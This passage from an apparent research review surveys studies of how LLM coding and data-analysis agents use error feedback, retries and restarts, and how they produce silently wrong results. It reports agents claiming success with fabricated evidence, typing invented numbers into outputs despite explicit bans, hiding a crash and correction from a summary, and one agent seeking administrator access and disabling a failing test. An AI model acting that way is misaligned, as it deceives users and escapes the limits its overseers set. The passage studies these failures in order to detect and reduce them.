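### Agents that could not run the project's code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, went further by removing nearly all execution feedback. They gave coding agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in public Python projects. The two commercial agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, both leading models of late 2025. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the prompt prohibited them from running tests or project scripts, and the software the project needed was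 not installed. They could still read and edit every file.

| Agent | Set of 100 bugs | Fixed without running project code | Fixed with free execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 points. Claude Code did not fully obey the instruction and still attempted about 0.8 test runs per bug, some of which worked. Its SWE-bench Verified runs were therefore repeated with the software itself blocking test commands. It fixed 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when it could run code freely. With only 100 bugs in each set, a real loss of a few points remains possible.

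The restriction cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its time by about half. Codex saved much less, at most 14% of tokens.

Based on the run records, execution may have helped so little partly because the commercial agents often had no failed first version to repair. They made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases. They also found the right file nearly as often without running anything. When the final fix was wrong, the agents' own tests often failed to reveal it. When an agent tested its edit for a bug it failed to fix in both conditions, its tests passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

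SWE-bench draws on bugs whose fixes were already public, so the models may have seen some of those fixes in training. Claude Code produced the same change in both conditions for only 24% of bugs and Codex for 1%, so the models were not simply reproducing memorized fixes. But familiarity with the projects could have reduced their need to run code.

The result applies only partly to analysis pipelines. An agent fixing a bug can learn most of what it needs from the project's source code, but the sales program depends on a column name and year labels that appear only in the data files.

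### Execution traces compared with new programs

In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment of November 2026, described in the previous section, feedback beat blind retries with an equal budget. They started with tasks that ordinary repair had failed to solve and showed the model the values of its program's variables during a failing test. On the practical Python tasks of BigCodeBench, the advantage over six blind attempts grew with model size.

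| Qwen2.5 model | Tasks left after ordinary repair | Solved by six blind attempts | Solved with one trace at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 320 | 26% | 29% |
| 14B | 258 | 25% | 33% |
| 32B | 222 | 20% | 28% |
| 72B | 214 | 16% | 27% |

A larger model leaves fewer tasks unsolved, and the ones left are harder for it. Writing one new program per task solved 10.9% of the tasks left by the 7B model but only 6.9% of those left by the 72B model. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model without feedback tends to write the same wrong program again, while a trace gives it new information.

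Traces also reduced anchoring to the failed program. In ordinary repair on BigCodeBench, 28% of the new programs were identical to the failed ones, compared with 8% when the model saw a trace. Verma's test output had no such clear effect, perhaps because it showed only that the final value was wrong, not where the program went wrong.

On competition problems, blind attempts solved 29 of 449 remaining tasks and the trace method solved 22, a difference that could be chance. Each configuration in the experiment ran only once. Ordinary repair had already failed on every task in the set, which puts it at a disadvantage. The results therefore allow a comparison between traces and blind attempts, but don't show that blind attempts are better than ordinary repair in general.

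### Missing facts and random slips

One way to reconcile these results is that an error message helps when it contains a fact the model lacks and adds little when the failure was a random slip. If the model slips and writes `total` for `totals`, a blind retry will very probably fix it, so an error message adds almost nothing. But suppose the model doesn't have the column names for the sales program and writes `region` instead of `Region` 99% of the time. Two blind retries have only a 2% chance of producing `Region`, while `KeyError: 'region'` shows immediately that the name was wrong.

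Several results fit this explanation:

- In the ABAP experiment of Wallraven and colleagues, where compiler messages supplied rules of an unfamiliar language, GPT-5 exceeded the estimated upper limit for blind retries.
- Execution traces, which can reveal a slip that the model keeps repeating, helped on practical tasks but not on competition problems.
- Most agents in the bug-fixing experiment lost little without execution, because the facts they needed were largely in files they could read.

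*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of new information more directly. Thirteen open models made up to ten attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming, linguistics and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, models that saw their earlier attempts but received no feedback scored 52.8% on average. They scored 57.0% with feedback they wrote themselves and 68.7% with feedback from the best of the other models. On the linguistics problems, the models' own feedback made almost no difference, while the best outside feedback raised the score from 12.0% to 21.6%. The scores with outside feedback are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected the model that gave the best feedback separately for each model tested.

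Two other results are consistent with the explanation but can't confirm it, because neither includes a comparison with blind retries. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote database queries that sometimes named nonexistent columns or tables. Repair fixed all the execution errors except timeouts and one undefined column, but it did not fix queries that ran and returned the wrong data. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tested models on code for particular versions of Python libraries. On tasks that needed newly added features, success rates were 25% to 50% without error feedback and 50% to 65% with it.

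The Eurostat results fit less well. The error message supplied information the model apparently lacked, that the checker prohibited `sys`, yet blind retries got most of the failed runs to work. This is probably because only about one program in six imported `sys`, so a new program usually avoided the mistake by chance. Missing information matters only if the model is likely to repeat the same mistake, as it did in the two runs that still imported `sys` at the end.

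Verma's results are a more serious exception. The test output gave the model the failing input and its correct answer, which the model may not have worked out for itself, but this helped no more, measurably, than simply saying that the program had failed. Small models may be unable to use such facts, or anchoring on the failed program may outweigh their benefit. İşcan's results favour the second explanation, because facts from the test run helped there, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed program.

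The explanation also does not cover when the model should receive the fact. Aphale and Singh (2026) examined this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, using programs that control a simulated robot arm. They collected 252 failed programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and allowed up to five further attempts for each. After a failure, the harness identified its type and added matching advice to the prompt, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it, but left out the failed program.

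| What the model received after a failure | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (blind retry) | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure in the same task | 86.1% |
| The same fixed advice for every failure in a task | 86.1% |
| Matched advice and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advice clearly helped, but it didn't have to match the error. The useful facts were about the task in general, and the model could have had them from the start. In a separate experiment, Aphale and Singh put the fixed advice into the first prompt and changed its instructions slightly. Success at the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts it reached 92.4%, compared with 89.6% when matched advice arrived only after a failure, a difference that was not statistically significant. The metadata card in the Eurostat experiment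 worked the same way, supplying codes and units before the model could guess them wrongly.

The very low result for editing the failed program looks like anchoring, although that condition also used different instructions. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, advice made no difference on the one task tested, because blind retries already recovered 52 of 55 failures.

Advice can also be wrong. One task required the robot to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard advice after a failed grasp was to hold the object at its centre. Recovery fell from 97.5% with blind retries to 82.5% with the advice.

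## Why repair loops stall and when to stop them

An agent that takes dozens of steps can make a mistake long before anything crashes. The error message then describes a late consequence of the mistake, and the agent may spend the rest of its budget repairing that consequence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens in 1,794 trajectories, each the full record of an agent's steps and their results in one run.

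The runs came from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven models worked on 89 of these tasks in three harnesses. Of the runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and human annotators checked and finalised them.

The study appeared in July 2026, but its models date mostly from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 45%, depending on the model and harness. Current frontier models probably fail less often, and perhaps in different ways.

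### From the mistake to the error message

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run:

- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure
- the lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of the failure, if there was one

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes git records. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still outside the repository. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page of the site there without an error. `git add -A` did not fail until step 23, when it gave the accurate message `not a git repository`, 21 steps after the mistake.

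Across all failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first visible sign at about step 16, roughly ten steps after the error. Agents often had less time to recover than the difference between the first two medians, because the median gap between error and lock-in within a run was only one step. In 239 runs, the gap was more than ten steps.

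In 58% of failed runs, the agent ignored, misread or failed to check information that would have prevented the decisive error. Most often, it acted on an unverified assumption (31%), as in the git example. Another 33% of failed runs were due to a lack of knowledge or skill, and 9% were due to the environment.

#### Testing where a run was lost

Such labels depend on hindsight. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested similar labels by experiment. They restored each of 47 failed bug-fixing runs by Qwen3.6-27B at many steps and let the agent continue repeatedly from each step. If the agent succeeds in 9 of 32 continuations from one step and in none from the next, the run probably became unrecoverable between those two steps.

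Four OpenAI models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not drop. A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so no single error was decisive.

The individual labels in *Failure as a Process* may therefore also be unreliable, but the early timing fits the measurements. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, usually no later than the agent's first edit.

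### What agents did next

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The researchers conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one. But timing could explain part of the gap. In failed runs, the first visible sign often came after recovery was already impossible, so many of those agents may have had nothing to respond to in time.

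Few agents stopped once the failure had locked in. The table sorts the failed runs by what the agent mostly did from then on.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
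| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Fabricated success occurred in 26% of failed runs and was the main behaviour in 15%. It usually began at or after the lock-in, so an agent's claim to have finished is least trustworthy when a repair loop has stalled.

### The Debugging Decay Index

For repairs of a single program, Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed calculating when to stop. They fitted an exponential curve to the effectiveness of successive attempts:

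E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here *t* is the number of repairs so far, E₀ is the success rate of the first program, and λ measures how quickly effectiveness falls. To find when it will have fallen by θ percent, they solve for *t*:

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval programming problems, the decay rate λ was 1.11, so effectiveness falls by half after 0.62 repairs and by 80% after 1.44. Rounding up gives restart points of one and two repairs. At the restart point, the harness clears the history of failed attempts and begins again from the task alone.

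The experiment allowed six attempts per problem, with or without fresh starts. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for six of the nine models.

| Model | Repair only | Fresh start at 50% decay | Fresh start at 80% decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
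| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

Fresh starts raised the score in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all nine models and lowered it by one problem in the other two. But they were not compared with six blind retries. Verma found that small models often do better with blind retries than with repair, so dropping repair altogether might have helped these models as much.

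The curve can also fall without the model getting worse at repair, because the easy problems are solved first and the harder ones remain, as in the earlier beta-distribution example.

The method is hard to apply when a model rarely fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 94% of the problems with its first program and the rest almost immediately, which left too few data points to fit a curve. A team using a current model would have to estimate λ on harder tasks of its own.

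### Capping the rounds and detecting repetition

The right cap on repair attempts depends on the task. Two repairs produced most of the gain on Arimbur's short Python programs, but GPT-5 kept improving its Spack recipes until about the fifteenth attempt. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping a recovery when it runs longer than successful ones typically do. Their median successful recovery took five steps, but a five-step limit would be too strict because up to half of the successful recoveries took longer.

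The length of a run is also a weak sign of failure. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested a rule that stopped runs of Qwen3.6-27B based only on step count. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the rule stopped only 20% of those that would have failed. A small model trained to read the agent's recent steps stopped 31%. A step cap is still necessary to limit costs, but most failing runs will continue until they reach it.

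Repetition is a more specific sign that a repair loop has stalled. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 software bugs and looked for any sequence of three commands that occurred at least three times. This check flagged every task on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted a fix, and it raised no false alarms for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. On one task, Gemini spent all 250 steps of every run repeating the same searches without editing a file.

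A harness can apply the same idea to programs and error messages, with some precautions:

- It should compare each new program with all earlier ones. When GPT-5 alternated between two errors in a Spack recipe, consecutive errors differed, so a check of only the last attempt would have missed the loop.
- It should compare the failing line as well as the message. If the sales program's `KeyError` moves from line 5 to line 8, the program has improved.
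- It should exclude temporary faults, such as timeouts from a data service.

Near-identical programs from successive repairs are a sign that the model is anchoring on its earlier attempt. If the last repair changed almost nothing and the same line still fails, another retry is unlikely to help.

### Checking the diagnosis before another fix

Simply telling agents to check their diagnosis before editing has worked poorly, even though repairing the wrong problem wasted the most steps. When Mehta required agents to state their understanding of the bug and their planned fix before the first edit, the success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Requiring GPT-5 to write a failing test first gave a success rate of 44.0%.

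In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with 223 failed bug-fixing runs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model from 2025. They restored each run to a point shortly before its first source code edit and let it continue in several ways.

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4.0% |
| A warning that its last reasoning step might be wrong | 5.8% |
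| A plan from a separate call to the same model | 5.4% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

All continuations ran at temperature 0, so an agent that received nothing new probably tended to repeat its earlier steps, and the 4.0% may underestimate what another random attempt would achieve. Even so, a second opinion from the same model added almost nothing, while a plan from a much stronger model helped considerably.

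When an analysis step fails, checking the data is probably more useful than reasoning further about the code. If the error is `KeyError: 'region'`, the harness can print the column names before asking for a repair, which gives the model a fact it may not have. None of these experiments tested such a check directly.

### Starting fresh without losing useful work

In principle, an agent should start again when a new run with the remaining budget is more likely to succeed than the current one. Shen and colleagues write this as R(x, B − t) > V(h_t), where R is the chance of success for a new run and V is the chance if the agent continues. Here *x* is the task, *B* the total step budget, *t* the number of steps used and h_t the history so far.

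They estimated that restarting at the first step where R exceeded V by at least 0.10 would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. The estimate assumes that the harness never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. Restarting where one of the OpenAI models flagged the first mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 points. Measuring V took hundreds of continuations per run, so a working pipeline can't use this method directly.

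Signals that take less compute perform badly early in a run. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 bug-fixing runs by three open models in two harnesses. After 20,000 tokens, its predictors could not predict which of two attempts at the same bug would succeed. The study then simulated stopping some runs at that point and starting again with the remaining budget. Continuing solved more bugs with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings, and seven of the other eight were ties.

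The main drawback of restarting is the lost work. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, a run that restarts after 20,000 has only 55,000 left and must explore the project again. For Qwen3.5 in the SWE-agent harness, continuing solved 28.7% of bugs, while restarting the half of runs with the lowest predicted success reduced this to 20.7%.

Wang and colleagues cleared the conversation but offered the new run the old edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for restarts without the edits. However, restarted runs received a fresh budget, and the method used 44% more tokens overall. For a short program, restarting from the task alone loses little. For a long analysis, it is probably better to clear the conversation but keep the converted data and other intermediate files, provided that the new run treats them as unverified.

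### Dividing six attempts

Suppose a harness can make six attempts at one step. A new program works 20% of the time, the first repair works 30% of the time, and each further repair is half as likely to work as the one before. These numbers are invented, but the success rate of repairs declines in a similar way to the fitted curves.

If the harness writes one program and repairs it five times, the probability that all six attempts fail is:

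0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × 0.98125 = 0.416

If the model writes three programs and repairs each once, the probability that every attempt fails is (0.8 × 0.7)³, or 0.176, so the chance of success rises from 58.4% to 82.4%. After one failed repair, a second repair has only a 15% chance of working. A new program has a 20% chance, and if it fails, its first repair has a 30% chance.

The best division between repairs and new programs depends on the type of failure. In the third column of the table, the model lacks a fact that the error message supplies, so a new program works 1% of the time, while the first repair works 90% of the time. In the last column, the model stays too close to its failed program, so the first repair works 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a new program.

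| Use of six attempts | Original example | Missing fact | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, five repairs | 58.4% | 96.5% | 34.6% |
| Two programs, two repairs each | 77.3% | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Three programs, one repair each | 82.4% | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Six new programs | 73.8% | 5.9% | 73.8% |

Generating three programs and repairing each once is a reasonable default if the type of failure is unknown. It does best in two of the three cases and is 11 points behind in the third.

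The calculation assumes that each new program is independent of the earlier ones, but Mehta's results show that this assumption can fail badly. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five runs and every fix was wrong. The wrong fixes for the same bug also resembled one another far more than fixes for different bugs did. If the model misreads the task in the same way every time, dividing the attempts differently will not help.

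Attempts can also differ in how many tokens they generate. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compared writing a new program with rewriting only the part where tests had located the fault. Sixteen local rewrites solved 6.8% of the tasks, while sixteen new programs solved 27.8% and even a single one solved 10.1%. Local rewriting solved more tasks only when the budget was below 372 generated tokens, which is too few for one complete program.

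Some methods decide during the run how to use each attempt. AB-MCTS (2025) balances writing new programs against refining existing ones. *GraphAHA* (2026) learns to estimate whether sampling, repair or a reasoned new implementation is most valuable at a given point.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a simpler rule for agents that keep a tree of program versions. When the same error recurs along a branch, the agent goes back to where it first appeared and chooses among the alternative versions there by Thompson sampling. Each version has a beta distribution representing its estimated quality. The agent draws a random number from each distribution and continues with the version that gets the highest number. This is usually a version with good results, but one with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest number too.

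### Handing over to another model or a person

If fresh starts keep producing the same mistake, a different model may avoid it. In the *PAUSE* experiment, plans from GPT-5.6 Sol were enough to recover 79 of the 223 failed runs, without it taking over the whole task. Starting new runs with the same plans recovered 81 but used 22% more of the smaller model's tokens. The experiment did not test how many bugs GPT-5.6 Sol would fix by itself.

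A second model can also make things worse. When Patel and colleagues gave the original agent plans from the weaker Qwen3-30B-Thinking for 178 bugs it had already fixed, 26 of the fixes were lost, compared with 10 when the agent resumed without a plan. A harness should therefore call a second model after a detected failure, and that model should be clearly stronger.

Agents can't fix some failures without human help, for example when they lack permission to change a file. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults of this kind into software repair tasks and tested eight models. The agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to recognise that they needed outside help, but about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to recognise that the source folder was read-only, but it kept trying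 to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool also led to a few premature requests on tasks that would have recovered, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it. For that model, the researchers added a rule-based monitor that prompted the agent to review its remaining work once the evidence was sufficient. After they removed the fault, the success rate was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

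The requests almost always named the obstacle, but 36% only partly described what the agent had done and tested. Whoever takes over then has to work out what the agent changed and whether it tested those changes. A harness can reduce this problem by attaching the latest program, its error and a list of changed files to every request.

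## Programs that run and return wrong results

A larger attempt budget does not help with silent errors, because the harness detects no failure and so does not retry. In the sales example, the harness would accept the totals with the missing year whether it allowed three attempts or thirty.

Repair can also create silent errors. The loop ends as soon as the program runs, but there are usually several ways to stop a crash, and only some of them give the right answer.

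### A crash repaired into a silent error

In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) had agents test 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data, then compared the agents' verdicts with those of human researchers. In one configuration, the agents first had to translate the analysis scripts into Python.

One of these scripts, written in R, loaded its data from a file named `data_clean_5pct.rds`. The agent's translation left out this step and assumed that a table called `data_clean` already existed. The program crashed with an accurate error message that `data_clean` was not defined. The agent then added a line that loaded `data_clean.rds`, which existed but was the wrong file. The program now ran to the end, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion about the claim.

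If the wrong file had not existed, the program would have crashed again. The agent might then have returned to the R script it had read earlier, which contained the correct name.

This single case does not show how often such repairs happen. Translation into Python helped overall, raising GPT-5's execution score from 78 to 94 out of 100 and its agreement with the human verdicts from 75 to 84. But models were still much better at running the analysis than at reaching the right verdict. In the main experiment, GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, each scored 95 for execution but matched the human verdict on only 77% and 67% of the claims. Always giving the same verdict would have matched 51%.

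### More successful runs, more wrong results

A higher execution rate can increase the number of wrong results a pipeline delivers. If a pipeline handles 1,000 steps, 80% of first programs run, and three quarters of those are correct, it delivers 200 wrong results. If repair then gets 180 of the 200 crashed programs to run, and 60% of these are correct, the number of wrong results rises to 272.

| | Without repair | With repair |
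|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 800 | 980 |
| Correct results | 600 | 708 |
| Wrong results delivered | 200 | 272 |
| Steps with no result | 200 | 20 |

The execution rate rises from 80% to 98% and correctness from 60% to 70.8%, but the pipeline also returns 36% more wrong results. Blind retries have the same effect. Any method that makes crashed programs run also adds wrong results unless every recovered program is correct.

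The share of delivered results that are wrong also rises, from 25% to 27.8%, because the repaired programs in this example are correct less often than those that ran on the first attempt. This difference is plausible in practice, since programs crash more often on hard tasks.

Whether repair is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong result. Let *q* be the share of recovered programs that are correct, *B* the benefit of a correct result and *C* the harm done by a wrong one. If a missing result does no harm, repair pays when:

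C / B < q / (1 − q)

If *q* is 60%, the harm from a wrong result must be less than 1.5 times the benefit of a correct one. In the Eurostat experiment, 6 of the 20 repaired runs were silently wrong, so the limit would be about 2.3 times. A draft chart that an analyst will check probably meets this condition, but an automatic payment may not.

### An audit of 580 failed runs

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those 580 runs (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. Only 84 of the 1,054 tasks ended with no result.

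Silent errors affected 38% of all tasks, even though the agent was designed to check its own work. The true figure may be higher, because the audit left out runs that earned partial credit.

The audit assigned each silent error to one of five categories. The examples in the table are invented and use the sales data.

| Category | Share of delivered results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | Includes a region that the task excluded |
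| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | Loses a year in a join |
| Wrong calculation | 11.8% for the last three categories together | Averages the sales instead of adding them |
| Wrong output | | Labels dollar amounts as euros |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | | Makes up a missing exchange rate |

In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row of the first with every row of the second and returned 25 rows instead of five. The program ran without an error because this is a valid database operation, used for example to list every combination of size and colour. In another task, a join dropped a whole year, as in the sales program.

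On the 104 tasks of one of the three collections, switching DS-STAR from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised its score only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.53. These scores reflect every kind of failure, so they do not show whether the number of silent errors changed.

#### Correct answers from wrong programs

A wrong program can also return the right answer by luck. Suppose an analyst asks for the number of customers excluding trial accounts, but the program doesn't exclude them. If the company has no trial accounts yet, the answer will be correct until the first one is created.

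Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, looked for such cases by checking the computation as well as the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, wrote database queries for 100 questions under three kinds of prompt. Between 82% and 84% of the queries ran, but only 20% to 24% returned the right answer. About half of the right answers (46% to 59%) came from queries that failed the check of the computation.

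With the simplest prompt, 39 queries passed the check, but only 9 of those returned results that matched the reference answers. Either the check missed many errors or the comparison was too strict, so the figure of one half is only a rough estimate.

### A clinical analysis repeated 27 times

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how silent errors arise. Its data came from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers had the original analysis script, so they could compare every result with a reference value.

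The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent between February and July 2026, through three interfaces: a chat window, a coding tool and a more autonomous mode called Cowork. They gave it three levels of instruction and repeated each combination of interface and instruction level three times, for 27 runs. In nine runs the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine it received the aims of the study, wrote an analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine the researchers gave it a detailed plan they had written.

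Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 eventually produced results. The table shows three of the errors.

| Error | Where it occurred | Reference value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inequality at a cut-off | 7 of 9 runs without the researchers' plan | 5,978 eyes | 5,794 eyes |
| Inclusion of a variable that the plan excluded | All 8 completed runs with the plan, with a clear effect in 4 | Hazard ratio 1.43 | 1.22 to 1.26 |
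| Too many separate follow-up intervals | 1 run with the plan | Concordance 0.749 | 0.867 |

The first error amounts to writing `<` where the analysis needs `<=`. It removed 184 eyes from the group but hardly changed the main result, a median time to good vision of 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. A reviewer who compared only the medians would have missed it.

In the second error, the agent included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. The hazard ratio here describes how much faster patients reached good vision if they could read five more letters on an eye chart at the start. In half of the runs, including the number of injections reduced this apparent advantage from 43% to about 22–26%.

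In the third case, the program split the follow-up data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This inflated the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients by outcome, so the wrong result looked better than the right one. A concordance of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The same run also reversed one of the study's findings, reporting that patients with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time. The output described this as a paradox instead of a reason to check the code.

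Detailed plans did not guarantee correct programs. One of the agent's best plans specified visual acuity as a numeric variable in the model, but the program treated it as categorical and crashed. The agent corrected the program, reran it, and summarized the new results without mentioning the crash or the correction. No one could reproduce the summary by running the original script.

An analysis can match the reference and still be unsound. Later tests showed that the original study's statistical model violated one of its own assumptions. The agents used the same kind of model and tested the assumption only when the researchers asked them to. The experiment covers only one dataset and one model, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere.

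### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Running an analysis several times and comparing the answers can expose random mistakes. But all six chat and coding-tool runs that worked from the study's aims returned the same wrong number, 5,794 eyes, so comparing them would not have exposed the error.

Mehta tested four models from 2025 and early 2026, with five runs on each of 50 software bugs. The results show this problem more broadly.

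| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs with a correct fix | Bugs with a wrong fix in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 always submitted a fix and Gemini often gave up. Ranking the two models by completed runs would therefore have wrongly put GPT-5 ahead.

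In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was converting a certain kind of data to another type without telling the user. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way, so comparing the two models would not have exposed the mistake. A second model can still be useful, because for 16 of the bugs, only one of the four models got all five fixes wrong.

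Consistent results are some evidence of correctness. Claude fixed 27 bugs in all five runs and submitted wrong fixes in all five runs for 7 others, so when its five runs had the same outcome, the fixes were correct about 79% of the time.

A majority vote across runs reduces occasional mistakes but reinforces common ones. Suppose a model misreads a task in 10% of runs and always gives the same wrong answer when it does. The majority of five independent runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the model misreads the task in 70% of runs, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time, more often than a single run.

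### Invented data

In most of the errors described so far, a program selected or processed real data wrongly. Sometimes an agent instead returns values that came from neither the data nor the requested calculation.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found programs that ran but returned wrong results in *PRBench*, which tested whether agents could reproduce 30 published physics papers. The agents had to write the simulations themselves and save the results in a required format. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions but 21% for the accuracy of its data.

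In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that then crashed, ran too slowly or did not converge. The agent filled the output files with hard-coded numbers, hand-fitted curves or values from a simplified formula instead of finding the cause. The files had the right format, so they would have passed a check of the output contract alone.

One task used a method for simulating quantum materials that improves its result by sweeping back and forth across the system. The agent's program repeated the warm-up stage instead of sweeping. Its plotting scripts drew decay curves from hard-coded constants rather than from the simulation's output. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

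Agents have invented data in other fields too:

- *Earth science.* *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that responded to a failed download by generating random numbers and storing them in variables named like the output of a climate model.
- *Flight bookings.* In a case from *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026), an agent never ran the flight search it needed. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, it made up two. The user then raised the limit, and it made up three more. Every row had the required format. A different design of the same system returned an empty table, which at least let the user see that something was wrong.

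#### What might cause it

The program files and run records show what the agents in the physics study did, but not why they typed in results when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents follow early instructions less closely as a long run goes on. The agents may also have given more weight to the demand for complete output files than to the ban. Repeating the ban just before the agent writes its files, and measuring whether fabrication falls, would help distinguish these explanations.

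Kaynar and colleagues provide better evidence about causes because they chose the tool faults deliberately. Their agents stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact in 38% of runs when a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file. In a separate test, they changed only what the faulty tool returned, and misleading partial data again caused far more false answers than a refusal. Preventing the models from reasoning in writing before they acted raised the overall rate of false answers by 8.3 percentage points.

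Many of these answers were real calculations on incomplete data, though Kaynar and colleagues call them all fabrications. In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added them up correctly but did not detect that the rest were missing, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

Among the stronger models, DeepSeek-V4 gave a false answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they reached the correct answer about equally often, in 68% and 63% of runs. When Claude Haiku failed, it was much less likely than DeepSeek-V4 to report the failure.

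#### Evidence from newer models

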